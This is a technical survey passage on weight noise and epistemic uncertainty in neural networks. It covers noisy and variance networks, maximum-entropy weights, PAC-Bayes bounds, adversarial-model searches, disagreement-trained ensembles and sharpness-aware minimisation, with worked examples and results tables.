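Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, trained game-playing agents with adjustable noise in their weights. Gradient descent set both the means and the noise levels from the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, without a prior or a reward for noise. They tested three agents on 57 Atari games. DQN and its refinement Dueling predict future rewards and normally explore by making occasional random moves. A3C learns which actions to take, and its training normally includes a bonus for unpredictable choices. Fortunato and colleagues removed the random moves and the bonus, leaving the weight noise as the only added source of exploration.

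The table shows median scores, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100:

| Agent | Usual exploration | Learned weight noise |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 83 | 123 |
| Dueling | 132 | 172 |
| A3C | 80 | 94 |

Some noise-free network always minimises the DQN loss, so Fortunato and colleagues checked whether the noise disappeared during training. They tracked the average size of the noise parameters in five games. This average fell in the last layer in every game. In the second-to-last layer, it fell in Pong and Beam Rider but rose in the other three.

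The collapse argument assumes a fixed loss and weights near a minimum. But an agent's data and targets change as it learns, and away from a minimum the curvature can be negative, so noise lowers the average loss. Either could explain the rise in noise. The rise also doesn't show that the predictions stayed varied. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights and noise going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves the unit's contribution unchanged, so noise can rise in one layer and fall in the next without making the predictions more varied.

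The higher scores are good evidence that learned noise helps these agents, but not that it represents their uncertainty. Fortunato and colleagues say that the distribution need not approximate a posterior, and that some of the benefit may come from easier optimisation instead of better exploration. DQN draws new noise before every action, so it can't act consistently on one hypothesis, as an agent that follows one ensemble member for an episode can.

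### Information stored in the noise

Noise can also survive because the network needs it to make predictions. Neklyudov, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Variance Networks*, studied layers in which every weight has a mean of zero and only the variances carry information. If unit $j$ receives inputs $a_i$ through weights with standard deviations $\sigma_{ij}$, its output before the activation function is

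$$b_j=\varepsilon_j\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i a_i^2\sigma_{ij}^2}.$$

Suppose the unit has two weights, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The input (1, 0) typically gives outputs about ten times as large in magnitude as those for (0, 1), though either sign is equally likely. Later layers can use the size of the output to distinguish the inputs. With several such units, an unusually large or small weight drawn in one of them matters less.

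Neklyudov and colleagues compared networks containing these layers with ordinary dropout networks:

| Data and network | One draw of the noise | Weights replaced by their means | Average of 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, dropout | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| MNIST, variance | 98.2% | 11.3% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 91.0% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10, variance | 91.3% | 10.0% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100, dropout | 77.5% | 79.8% | 81.7% |
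| CIFAR-100, variance | 76.9% | 5.0% | 82.2% |

Without the noise, the variance networks' accuracy falls to chance or close to it. To rule out the possibility that the activation function turns the symmetric noise into an informative average, Neklyudov and colleagues used a layer of tanh units without bias terms, which kept the average output at exactly zero. Networks with one such layer still reached at least 99.2% accuracy on MNIST.

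They did not fix the means at zero when training the networks in the table. They started with Gaussian dropout, in which a weight with mean $\mu$ has variance $\alpha\mu^2$, and let training adjust one $\alpha$ for each layer. In some layers $\alpha$ grew past ten million. The KL term encourages this growth. For one of their priors, it equals $\log(1+1/\alpha)$ up to a constant factor, and this logarithm is 0.69 at $\alpha=1$ and 0.01 at $\alpha=100$. That prior is a normal distribution whose variance is chosen to suit the learned weights, so as $\alpha$ grows, the prior approaches the approximate posterior and the penalty approaches zero.

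More flexible approximations had lower evidence lower bounds on MNIST. The bound was −4.0 with the means fixed at zero, −17.4 with one $\alpha$ per layer and −228 with a separate mean and variance for every weight. The last family contains the first, so its best bound must be at least as high, but training reached a worse solution. Comparisons of trained results may therefore reflect how easy each variational family is to optimise.

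These networks show that weight noise doesn't always measure uncertainty about the weights. Blundell and colleagues could delete weights whose means were small relative to their standard deviations, with little loss of accuracy. In a variance layer every weight has a mean of zero, yet the layer is essential because the standard deviations of its weights help later layers identify the input.

### The best distribution when entropy has a reward

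The most direct way to keep noise from collapsing is to reward it. Suppose we choose a distribution $q$ over the weights to minimise the average loss minus $\lambda$ times the entropy, measured in nats:

$$F(q)=\mathbb E_{q(w)}[L(w)]-\lambda H[q].$$

To find the best $q$ among all distributions, define

$$q^*(w)=\frac{e^{-L(w)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\int e^{-L(w)/\lambda}\,dw,$$

and assume that $Z$ is finite. Then $L(w)=-\lambda\log q^*(w)-\lambda\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives

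$$F(q)=\lambda\,\mathbb E_{q(w)}\big[\log q(w)-\log q^*(w)\big]-\lambda\log Z=\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)-\lambda\log Z.$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $q=q^*$, so $q^*$ is the unique optimum.

Now let the loss be the average negative log likelihood over $N$ examples, $L(w)=-\frac1N\log p(D\mid w)$, and set $\lambda=1/N$. Then $L(w)/\lambda=-\log p(D\mid w)$, and

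$$q^*(w)\propto p(D\mid w).$$

This is the exact posterior under a flat prior, one that gives every setting of the weights the same density.

If the loss is quadratic with curvature $h$, then $q^*$ is a normal distribution with variance $\lambda/h$. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the noise collapses as before. With $\lambda=1/N$ the variance is $1/(Nh)$, which shrinks with more data at the same rate as a posterior's variance. With a fixed $\lambda$, the variance does not shrink in this way. In the one-weight model with unit noise and every input equal to 1, the average loss has a curvature of 1, so $\lambda=0.01$ gives a standard deviation of 0.1 at every sample size. This matches the flat-prior posterior for 100 examples but is ten times too wide for 10,000. Any $\lambda$ other than $1/N$ gives the flat-prior posterior at a temperature of $\lambda N$.

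### Maximum weight entropy

*Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2023) turns this objective into a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The method keeps a trained network's weights as fixed means and learns only the noise around them.

One argument against the usual priors starts from all the networks that fit the training data acceptably. If we don't know which of these is right, the disagreement among them should determine our uncertainty. Weight decay, small random starting weights and narrow normal priors restrict the search to networks with small weights. Networks with large weights may fit just as well but behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Tuning settings by performance on familiar held-out data makes this worse, because it favours narrow distributions and doesn't test predictions on unfamiliar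 inputs.

In one example, a network counted vehicles in street-camera images. Raindrops on the lens hid many of the cars, and the annotator counted only the visible ones. A deep ensemble's predicted ranges stayed narrow and nearly matched these low counts, while the maximum-entropy network's ranges widened. A score based on the recorded counts would probably have favoured the ensemble, even though nobody could see how many cars there were.

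In linear regression, the best variance for each weight is $\lambda/a^2$, where $a^2$ is the average squared value of its input in the training data. (De Mathelin and colleagues' $\lambda$ absorbs a constant factor.) Weights on inputs that are usually near zero get a lot of noise, so the predictions spread out when those inputs are large in a new example.

Independent noise misses directions in which the inputs vary little because they are correlated. A second version therefore aligns the noise with the main directions of variation in each layer's inputs. Suppose two inputs each have an average square of 1 and an average product of 0.9. The predictive variances are:

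| Noise | Input (1, 1) | Input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2λ | 2λ |
| Aligned | 1.05λ | 20λ |

Both versions raise the training loss by the same amount, but the aligned one produces far more uncertainty on the kind of input that was rare in training. In this linear case, with a suitable $\lambda$, its covariance equals that of the flat-prior posterior.

De Mathelin and colleagues tested detection on eight regression datasets. They trained on the middle half of each dataset and treated the outer half as unfamiliar, then did the reverse. The figures show how often an unfamiliar input ranked as more uncertain than a familiar one:

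| Method | Outer half unfamiliar | Middle half unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 75.9% | 67.6% |
| One network, mean-field variational inference | 78.9% | 50.7% |
| One network, independent maximum-entropy noise | 77.6% | 59.0% |
| One network, aligned maximum-entropy noise | 88.2% | 86.1% |
| Five networks, aligned maximum-entropy noise | 92.7% | 87.3% |

They ran each test only once, but the gains from aligned noise are large on average. Without alignment, a single network did worse than the best existing methods, but an ensemble of five scored 85.9% and 71.4%, higher than any of them.

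They also entered the independent version in OpenOOD, a benchmark of image classifiers with more than thirty competing methods. A single network came third at detecting classes held back from training, second on datasets similar to the training data and eighth on very different ones. An ensemble of five came first in the first two tests and third in the last.

Predictions on familiar inputs got worse. In the regression tests, the prediction ranges were on average more than 50 times as wide as the deep ensemble's. De Mathelin and colleagues recommend using the full noise to detect unfamiliar inputs and a clipped version to predict familiar ones. Clipping brought the ranges for five networks with aligned noise back to about the ensemble's width. This is sensible engineering, but a single set of beliefs about the weights would supply both answers. The problem with black pixels described earlier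 is also more extreme here. The loss has no curvature with respect to a weight on a pixel that is always black, so nothing in the objective limits the weight's noise.

The method used in practice also departs from the theory. De Mathelin and colleagues found the logarithm in the entropy formula unstable, so they rewarded the sum of the standard deviations instead. In the quadratic case, this makes the best standard deviation proportional to $1/h$ rather than $1/\sqrt h$. A weight with a hundredth of another's curvature therefore gets 100 times as much noise, compared with ten times under the entropy objective. They also save the noise levels only while the loss on held-out data stays below a threshold, so the final noise levels depend partly on when training stops.

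### Whether the prior has gone

An objective with an entropy reward has no explicit prior, and one can defend it without Bayes' rule. Under the maximum entropy principle, we choose the most spread-out distribution whose average loss is acceptable, and the loss we accept determines $\lambda$. In the quadratic case, the noise on each weight adds $\lambda/2$ to the average loss, whatever the curvature. If a model has 1,000 weights and we tolerate an increase of 0.05, then $\lambda=0.0001$. This matches the flat-prior posterior only if there are 10,000 examples. With a million examples, the same tolerance would give the noise ten times the standard deviation of that posterior.

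The principle gives a different reason for the objective, and possibly a different $\lambda$. But with the log likelihood and $\lambda=1/N$, the result is a posterior. De Mathelin and colleagues acknowledge that their objective matches the evidence lower bound under a uniform prior on a bounded set of weights. They also tried ordinary variational inference with an extremely wide normal prior, fixed means and aligned noise. It detected unfamiliar inputs 84% of the time when the outer half was unfamiliar and 78% when the middle half was, compared with 80% and 66% under a narrow prior. Much of the method's benefit is therefore available within the Bayesian framework.

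The flat prior is also hard to defend as a neutral choice, because it depends on how we write the weights. Take a model with one positive weight $w$ that gives a waiting time $t$ the density $we^{-wt}$. We could equally well describe the model by $\log w$ or by the average waiting time, $1/w$. Each description assigns the same likelihood to any data, but maximising entropy gives different answers. If the observed times average one minute, the mean of $w$ under each optimum is:

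| Quantity whose entropy we maximise | 2 observations | 100 observations |
|---|---|---|
| $w$ | 1.5 | 1.01 |
| $\log w$ | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| $1/w$ | 0.5 | 0.99 |

A KL divergence doesn't have this problem, because changing the coordinates changes $q$ and the prior in the same way. Entropy involves only $q$, so choosing the coordinates amounts to choosing a prior. Data reduce this effect for weights they determine well, but it remains for weights they don't determine, which matter most for unfamiliar inputs.

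In neural networks, a flat prior over unbounded weights can also leave the objective without an optimum. Suppose the output depends on two weights only through their product $ab$, as it does along an active path through a ReLU unit. Multiplying $a$ by ten and dividing $b$ by ten leaves the loss unchanged. The integral of $e^{-L/\lambda}$ over all pairs therefore contains the factor $\int db/|b|$, which is infinite. The same divergence made the posterior improper in Gaussian dropout. De Mathelin and colleagues avoid it by fixing the means, restricting the form of the noise and limiting training, but these restrictions partly determine how much uncertainty the network expresses.

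Another way to avoid a posterior over weights is to reward diversity elsewhere in the network. In *Diversity inducing Information Bottleneck in Model Ensembles*, Sinha, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2020) trained several output branches on shared features, with a loss that made the branches' random internal signals differ. They describe this as turning sampling into optimisation, with no true posterior over weights to approximate. However, the loss also pushes these signals towards a standard normal distribution, so a similar assumption remains.

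### Reasons for noise that don't depend on belief

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") limit how often randomly drawn networks make mistakes on new data. Let $\hat r(w)$ be a classifier's error rate on $N$ independent training examples and $r(w)$ its expected error rate on new examples from the same source. Fix any distribution $p$ over the weights before seeing the data. A standard form of the bound states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training data, every distribution $q$ satisfies

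$$\mathbb E_{q}[r(w)]\le\mathbb E_{q}[\hat r(w)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\log(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the bound exceeds the training error by 7 percentage points if the KL divergence is 500 nats, and by 22 if it is 5,000. If $p$ is a normal distribution, a single noise-free network has infinite KL divergence from it, which makes the bound useless. Noise is therefore needed for a useful bound, even if $p$ doesn't represent anyone's beliefs. Related bounds that are linear in the KL divergence are minimised by a distribution proportional to $p(w)e^{-L(w)/\lambda}$, which is the earlier formula with a prior restored.

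The bound doesn't support an unlimited flat prior, because $p$ has to add up to one. If $p$ is uniform between $-B$ and $B$ for each of $d$ weights, and $q$ stays within those limits, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=d\log(2B)-H[q].$$

More entropy in $q$ improves the bound, but doubling $B$ while keeping $q$ fixed adds 0.69 nats per weight. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, this alone would make the bound useless. The bound also covers only new examples from the same source, and it concerns the average error of individual networks. It gives no reason to think that their disagreement on an unfamiliar input reflects the right amount of uncertainty.

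Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas offer a broader justification in *Generalized Variational Inference*. They argue that the usual defence of Bayes' rule assumes a prior that reflects all our information, a likelihood that can describe the true process, and unlimited computation. Their alternative, the Rule of Three, relaxes all three assumptions:

$$q^*=\arg\min_{q\in\Pi}\Big\{\mathbb E_{q(w)}\Big[\sum_i\ell(w,x_i)\Big]+D(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

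The user chooses a loss $\ell$, a divergence $D$ and a set $\Pi$ of allowed distributions. For example, someone interested only in a median can use the absolute error without describing how the data arise. *Frequentist Consistency of Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) notes that with the KL divergence, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule or variational inference, depending on $\Pi$.

Variational inference finds the best answer to the Bayesian objective within its family, so Knoblauch and colleagues call it irrational to accept that objective and then choose another member of the family. They attribute the success of rival approximations to an unsuitable original objective or family, and say it would be better to choose a suitable objective openly. *Confronting Uncertainty in Mechanism-AI Coupled Dynamical Systems via Optimal Transport* (2026) still recommends the framework for this flexibility,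 including the option to use divergences less sensitive to a poor prior.

This flexibility makes the width of the noise depend on the choice of divergence. Take the one-weight model with a standard normal prior and unit noise, and let $D$ be half the squared Wasserstein distance. After $N$ observations, the optimal generalised posterior has standard deviation $1/(N+1)$, while the exact posterior has $1/\sqrt{N+1}$. An ensemble with random anchors but no target noise has the same spread as the generalised posterior. Both posteriors concentrate on the right weight as data accumulate, but after 100 observations the generalised one is about a tenth as wide as the exact one.

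The Wasserstein answer also depends on whether the data arrive together. Processing four observations at once gives a standard deviation of 0.2, but processing two and using the result as the prior for the other two gives 0.11. The exact posterior's standard deviation is 0.45 either way. Anyone who reads the Wasserstein answer as a degree of belief has to explain why the same four observations should justify more confidence when they come in two batches.

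## Weights searched for by an adversary

Maximum weight entropy adds noise to the weights wherever the network can still fit the training data, regardless of which input the prediction is for. One can also start from a particular input and search for weights that fit the training data well but change the prediction for that input. If such weights exist, the training data may not determine the prediction.

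Researchers call this search adversarial, but they use the same word for two other procedures. In worst-case training, an adversary changes the weights or the inputs to raise the loss, and the network is trained to keep the loss low despite these changes. In adversarial variational Bayes, a second network, the discriminator, helps fit an approximate posterior. Neither procedure uses the adversary's success to measure uncertainty.

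### Adversarial models

Schweighofer and colleagues start from a trained reference network with weights $w$ and a new input $x$. Other weights $\tilde w$ are an adversarial model if

$$\big|\log p(w\mid D)-\log p(\tilde w\mid D)\big|\le\gamma\quad\text{and}\quad d\big(p(y\mid x,w),\,p(y\mid x,\tilde w)\big)\ge\Lambda,$$

where $d$ is a distance between predictions, such as the KL divergence. The number $\gamma$ limits the difference in log posterior density, and $\Lambda$ sets how large the disagreement has to be. Schweighofer and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which the judges become uncertain if the defence has an equally plausible account of what happened.

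To find such a model, they look for the change $\delta$ in the weights that solves

$$\max_\delta\; d\big(p(y\mid x,w),\,p(y\mid x,w+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \log p(w\mid D)-\log p(w+\delta\mid D)\le\gamma.$$

In practice the search works as follows:

1. Start from the reference weights and pick a class.
2. Take gradient steps that raise the probability of that class at $x$, with a penalty if the training loss exceeds the reference network's loss by more than a set allowance.
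3. Increase the strength of the penalty as the search goes on, which forces the weights back towards a good fit.
4. Repeat for the other classes.

Schweighofer and colleagues first tried to maximise the disagreement directly, without picking a class. But separate searches found similar networks, and often only raised the probability of the reference network's most probable class.

### Searching in order to estimate an integral

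The search might look like an alternative to Bayesian averaging, but Schweighofer and colleagues use it to estimate a posterior integral:

$$\int \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x,w)\,\|\,p(y\mid x,\tilde w)\big)\,p(\tilde w\mid D)\,d\tilde w.$$

This is the average divergence from the reference network's prediction to those of all possible networks, weighted by their posterior probability. The epistemic term of the entropy formula instead compares each network's prediction with the average prediction. Using a reference network suits someone who has already chosen a network and wants to know how far to trust it.

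Sampling from the posterior can estimate this integral poorly. Suppose networks with a total posterior probability of 1% have a divergence of 10 nats from the reference, and all the others have a divergence of zero. The integral is 0.1. Ten posterior draws will include none of the divergent networks 90% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero. If one of the ten draws is a divergent network, the estimate is 1.

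Importance sampling draws from a different distribution $q$ and corrects for this by multiplying each draw's contribution by the posterior density divided by $q$. If half the draws in the example come from the dissenting 1%, each of these has an importance weight of 0.02 and contributes 0.2, while the others contribute nothing. The estimate from ten draws has a standard deviation of 0.03 around the correct 0.1, compared with 0.31 for posterior draws. The variance is lowest when $q$ is proportional to the whole product under the integral, and the adversarial search looks for network weights where this product is large.

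This argument is sound for any method that draws a few networks from the posterior. But weighting the networks correctly requires the posterior probability of the region around each one, which the search doesn't measure. Schweighofer and colleagues instead use all the networks visited during the searches and weight each by $e^{-\text{loss}/T}$, with a temperature $T$ that they tune. They acknowledge that using the intermediate networks may bias the estimate. If the loss in these weights is averaged over the training examples, as it is in their search, the MNIST temperature of 0.001 gives the 60,000 training digits the influence of 1,000. The result is therefore a score motivated by the integral, and its size depends on how they tune $T$.

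### How well the search does

The most direct test used the two-moons dataset, in which the two classes form interlocking crescents in a plane. Schweighofer and colleagues treated the map of epistemic uncertainty from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as correct and compared the other methods' maps with it. Their own method's map was the closest. Ensembles, dropout and the other approximations were too confident in two corners far from the boundary between the classes, where all their sampled networks predicted the same class.

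In an example with three classes and 63 training points, none of the 50 ensemble members or 1,000 dropout passes predicted a particular class at a new point off to one side, even though networks that predicted it could fit the data well. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the adversarial search both found networks that gave this class more probability.

The larger tasks had no reference posterior to compare with, so the tests measured how often a model was more uncertain about an image it should be unsure of than about an ordinary one. ImageNet-O images belong to none of the standard ImageNet classes, but ordinary classifiers confidently assign them to one. ImageNet-A images show objects from the standard classes that ordinary classifiers confidently misclassify.

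| Source of the uncertainty score | ImageNet-O | ImageNet-A | Network's own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the reference network | 0.626 | 0.792 | 0.867 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.680 | 0.827 | 0.796 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.709 | 0.874 | 0.780 |
| Ensemble of ten last layers | 0.562 | 0.686 | 0.657 |
| Adversarial search | 0.753 | 0.872 | 0.904 |

Schweighofer and colleagues write that dropout beat the ensemble on ImageNet-O, but in their reported results the ensemble did better. They chose the search's learning rate and the growth rate of its penalty based on results on ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A, and tuned the temperature and number of steps separately for each task. Some of the search's advantage over the ensemble may come from this tuning.

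The tests on handwritten digits are cleaner. Every method was tuned on pictures of clothing and then tested on three other sets of characters. The search scored 0.994, 0.937 and 0.992, slightly higher on each set than an ensemble of ten, which scored 0.990, 0.924 and 0.983.

The ImageNet search found useful disagreement by changing only the last layer, whereas the ensemble of last layers performed poorly. Training a last layer alone is a convex problem, so random restarts tend to reach nearly the same solution, as they do in linear regression, and disagree very little.

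The search has to run for every new input. It took about 4 seconds of GPU time per digit and 45 per ImageNet image, but a search limited to the most probable classes still beat dropout at equal computation. Searching separately for each input also can't give joint predictions, because it finds different disagreeing networks for each image.

### The largest change in a prediction that the data allow

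For a linear model, the result of the search measures uncertainty by itself, with no integral to estimate. Suppose the prediction is $w^\top x$ and the log posterior is quadratic around its peak, so that moving the weights by $\delta$ lowers it by $\frac12\delta^\top A\delta$. The posterior is then normal with covariance $A^{-1}$, and the prediction at $x$ has variance $s^2=x^\top A^{-1}x$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any change that costs at most $\gamma$ satisfies

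$$(\delta^\top x)^2=\Big((A^{1/2}\delta)^\top(A^{-1/2}x)\Big)^2\le(\delta^\top A\delta)\,(x^\top A^{-1}x)\le 2\gamma s^2.$$

The change $\delta=\sqrt{2\gamma}\,A^{-1}x/s$ reaches this limit, so

$$\max_{\frac12\delta^\top A\delta\,\le\,\gamma}\delta^\top x=\sqrt{2\gamma s^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.5$, the largest change the adversary can make is exactly one posterior standard deviation.

Suppose two uncorrelated weights have curvatures of 100 and 1, and the loss may rise by 0.5 nats. At the input (1, 0), where the prediction depends only on the first weight, the prediction can change by at most $\sqrt{2\times0.5/100}$, or 0.1. At (0, 1) it can change by at most 1. These limits equal the posterior standard deviations of the predictions. In general, moving a prediction with posterior standard deviation $s$ by $\Delta$ requires a loss increase of $\Delta^2/(2s^2)$ nats, so moving it by 1 requires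 50 nats at the first input and 0.5 at the second.

This identity gives people who distrust priors a reason to use the same width, one that doesn't depend on beliefs about the weights. With a flat prior, the allowance limits only the loss of log likelihood, and the predictions the adversary can reach form a profile likelihood interval. In this linear model, an allowance of 1.92 nats gives an interval of 1.96 standard deviations on each side, which contains the correct value in 95% of repeated datasets if the noise is normal with known variance.

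The allowance has to apply to the total log likelihood. A fixed allowance in the average loss permits an equally large change however much data there is, which is the same error that a fixed entropy reward produced. Schweighofer and colleagues' definition uses the log posterior, but their search applies the allowance to the average loss.

As with maximum weight entropy, a flat prior does not limit weights that do not affect the training loss. The choice of prior, or a restriction on the search, then determines how far the prediction can move.

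### Where the worst case and the posterior part ways

The identity relies on the log posterior having a single quadratic peak. Suppose a network's posterior instead has two equally probable peaks, one giving predictions near 0 and the other near 10, and the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1 within each peak. The prediction's overall standard deviation is 5. With $\gamma=0.5$, a search that stays near the first peak finds a change of 0.1, while one that can jump between peaks finds a change of 10.1. Neither is close to 5, and the result depends on the optimiser.

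An adversarial search also doesn't account for how much probability an extreme hypothesis has. Suppose the second peak is just as high but so narrow that it contains only 0.1% of the posterior probability. The posterior standard deviation falls to about 0.33, but an unrestricted search still finds a change of about 10. Knowing about that peak may help someone who must avoid a rare disaster, but the size of the worst case is a poor guide to how likely the disaster is.

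When a network has many weights, the phrase "fits about as well as the reference" is also too vague to determine the amount of uncertainty. In a normal posterior over $d$ weights, a typical draw has a log density about $d/2$ below the peak, which is 500,000 nats for a million weights. An allowance of 0.5 therefore excludes practically every network that the posterior would produce, and it gives the right width only because the adversary uses all of it in a single direction. If we instead set the allowance so that typical draws count as plausible, the adversary can move any prediction by $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}$, or 1,000, posterior standard deviations.

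Large networks can often fit one extra training example whatever its label, so an adversarial model may exist for nearly every input, including ordinary ones, and we learn little from finding one. The size of the penalty for disagreeing can still distinguish between inputs. But if the contradicting network fits the training data equally well, only the prior or the limits of the search can make that penalty larger.

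### Ensembles trained to disagree

An adversary can also look for one network that disagrees on many inputs at once. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) uses this search to counter the tendency of ordinary training to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the labels. If both texture and shape identify an object in the training images, every member of a plain ensemble may learn the texture and ignore the shape. The members will then agree even where texture is misleading.

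Their argument uses a worst case. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of networks that fit the training data best, and suppose that at least one of them is also right on inputs from a new setting. Nobody knows which one it is, but the loss of a first network $h_1$ on those inputs can't exceed its loss against the most contradictory member of $\mathcal H$:

$$L_{\text{new}}(h_1,h_{\text{true}})\le\max_{h_2\in\mathcal H}L_{\text{new}}(h_1,h_2).$$

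Pagliardini and colleagues therefore train a second network to fit the labelled data and disagree with the first on unlabelled inputs from the new setting. With two classes, the penalty for agreement is minus the logarithm of the probability that labels drawn separately from the two networks' predictions differ. If both networks give the same class a probability of 90%, the penalty is 1.71. If one gives it 90% and the other 10%, the penalty falls to 0.20. The second network can't lower the penalty by relying on texture as the first one does, so training encourages it to learn shape.

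The bound needs no prior, but it requires that some network in $\mathcal H$ be right in the new setting. It also gives the worst loss over all the new inputs together, which may be far larger than the actual loss. Both the bound and the trained disagreement depend on the choice of unlabelled inputs.

The unlabelled data may include familiar inputs, on which the networks ought to agree. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, describe a hospital that receives a batch of unlabelled X-rays every week, some of which may show a new disease. They train each ensemble member to give the original training images their correct labels and to assign a single class to the whole batch, using a different class for each member.

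The method depends on stopping training at the right time. When a member is trained to give a familiar X-ray the wrong label, similar X-rays in the labelled data have the correct one, and networks tend to fit such conflicting labels late. The member fits a false label on an X-ray of a new disease early because the labelled data contains no similar X-rays. Țifrea and colleagues stop training each member when its accuracy on held-out familiar images is highest. They prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a two-layer network trained on data in well-separated clusters.

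When half the classes in a dataset were new, the detection scores were:

| Dataset | Plain ensemble | Members trained to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The comparison favours the new method, since it had access to unlabelled images of the new classes and the plain ensemble didn't. The results are good evidence that training the members to disagree helps to detect new classes. But if training continues too long, the members also disagree about familiar images, so the amount of disagreement depends partly on when training stops.

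Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, use no unlabelled data. They train several copies of the last two layers of an ImageNet classifier in parallel, and reward disagreement on training images that are hard for the ensemble. A 50-member ensemble trained this way classified 50.6% of the ImageNet-A images correctly, compared with 38.8% for a plain ensemble of the same size.

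To measure disagreement, they take the highest probability that any member gives to each class and add these up. The sum is 1 if all the members give the same probabilities, and 2.4 for the three earlier networks that each gave 0.8 to a different animal.

The strength of the reward matters a great deal. In the setting that best detected corrupted photographs, the five members chose five different classes on almost every ordinary validation image, so at most one of them could be right. The score still detected corruption, averaging 3.98 on ordinary images and 4.46 on heavily corrupted ones. A method can therefore rank inputs usefully even when its disagreement bears no sensible relation to what the training data support. In another setting, which Rubinstein and colleagues selected for detecting objects from new classes, the members gave an average of only 1.36 different answers on ordinary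 images.

### The conflictual loss

In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) say that epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows and rise when the model becomes more flexible. They prove that, under an exact posterior, independent new examples can't raise the epistemic term on average, though a particular example may.

The condition on flexibility has weaker support. Fellaji and colleagues show that it holds for a simple linear regression in which every weight keeps the same prior as weights are added. People who use Bayesian neural networks usually narrow the prior on each weight as the network widens, so a small network is no longer a special case of a large one in the sense the condition requires.

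The experiments used ensembles of ten networks on three image datasets, with many combinations of network size and training set size. For plain ensembles, a larger training set lowered the epistemic uncertainty term in 42% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. A larger network raised it in at most 17% of cases, in line with the earlier finding that larger ensemble members disagree less.

Their remedy gives each member a favourite class $c$ and trains it on the conflictual loss:

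$$L_c(w)=-\sum_{i}\Big(\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)+\lambda\log p(c\mid x_i,w)\Big).$$

With $\lambda=0.05$, this is like adding one false example of class $c$ for every 20 real ones. The members then disagree when there is little data. The ensembles met both conditions in at least 96% of cases on every dataset, and their average accuracy was slightly higher than that of plain ensembles. Detection of unfamiliar images improved from 69% to 74% for networks trained on CIFAR-10, but fell from 88% to 86% for those trained on MNIST.

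Meeting the conditions doesn't make the amount of uncertainty right. Suppose the labels contain no noise and the network can output any probabilities it needs. The loss at a training input is lowest when a member gives the correct class a probability of 95.2% and its favourite class 4.8%. With ten classes and one member for each, the epistemic term at that input is 0.14 bits regardless of the training set's size, because the number of false examples grows in proportion to the number of real ones. A fixed prior would lose influence as real examples accumulate.

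### Training against the worst case

In worst-case training, the adversary tries to raise the loss instead of keeping it low. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks for weights whose neighbours also fit well. It minimises

$$\max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\le\rho}L(w+\varepsilon)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the greatest distance the adversary may move the weights. Variational inference with a normal distribution of fixed standard deviation $\sigma$ has a similar objective, with an average over random $\varepsilon$ in place of the maximum. Suppose a loss has two equally low minima, with curvatures of 100 and 1. A worst-case change of size 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 at the sharp minimum and 0.005 at the flat one. In one dimension, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the average loss by the same amounts, so both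 methods prefer the flat minimum.

Möllenhoff and Khan (2022), in *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes*, prove a closer connection. They treat minus the expected loss as a function of the approximate posterior's mean and second moments, and replace it with its tightest convex lower bound. The formula for this bound includes a maximum over normal distributions. These can shrink to a point, so the maximum comes from a single worst setting of the weights, and the expected loss gives way to

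$$\max_\varepsilon\Big\{L(w+\varepsilon)-\frac{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big\}.$$

A looser version of the evidence lower bound penalises the distance an adversary moves the weights, whereas sharpness-aware minimisation limits that distance to a fixed $\rho$. Möllenhoff and Khan show that for every $\rho$ there is a penalty setting $\sigma$ that, with a suitable weight decay, gives the same best weights, provided the worst change uses the whole distance allowed. Sharpness-aware minimisation therefore finds the mean of an approximate posterior under this looser bound.

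This explains why the two methods favour similar solutions, but the mean alone doesn't express epistemic uncertainty. The theorem holds $\sigma$ fixed, and people usually choose $\rho$ for accuracy. Möllenhoff and Khan therefore use the relaxed objective to learn a separate variance for each weight. On a classification problem with two weights, the resulting predictions looked similar to those of the exact posterior, while ordinary sharpness-aware minimisation was overconfident.

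They also trained a network with 270,000 weights on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. Accuracy was 86.6% with plain gradient descent, 87.5% with sharpness-aware minimisation and 88.7% with their method, which averaged 32 draws. The calibration errors were 8.4, 7.1 and 1.6 percentage points respectively. So the method is well calibrated on images like those it was trained on, but the evidence that its spread matches a posterior comes only from toy problems.

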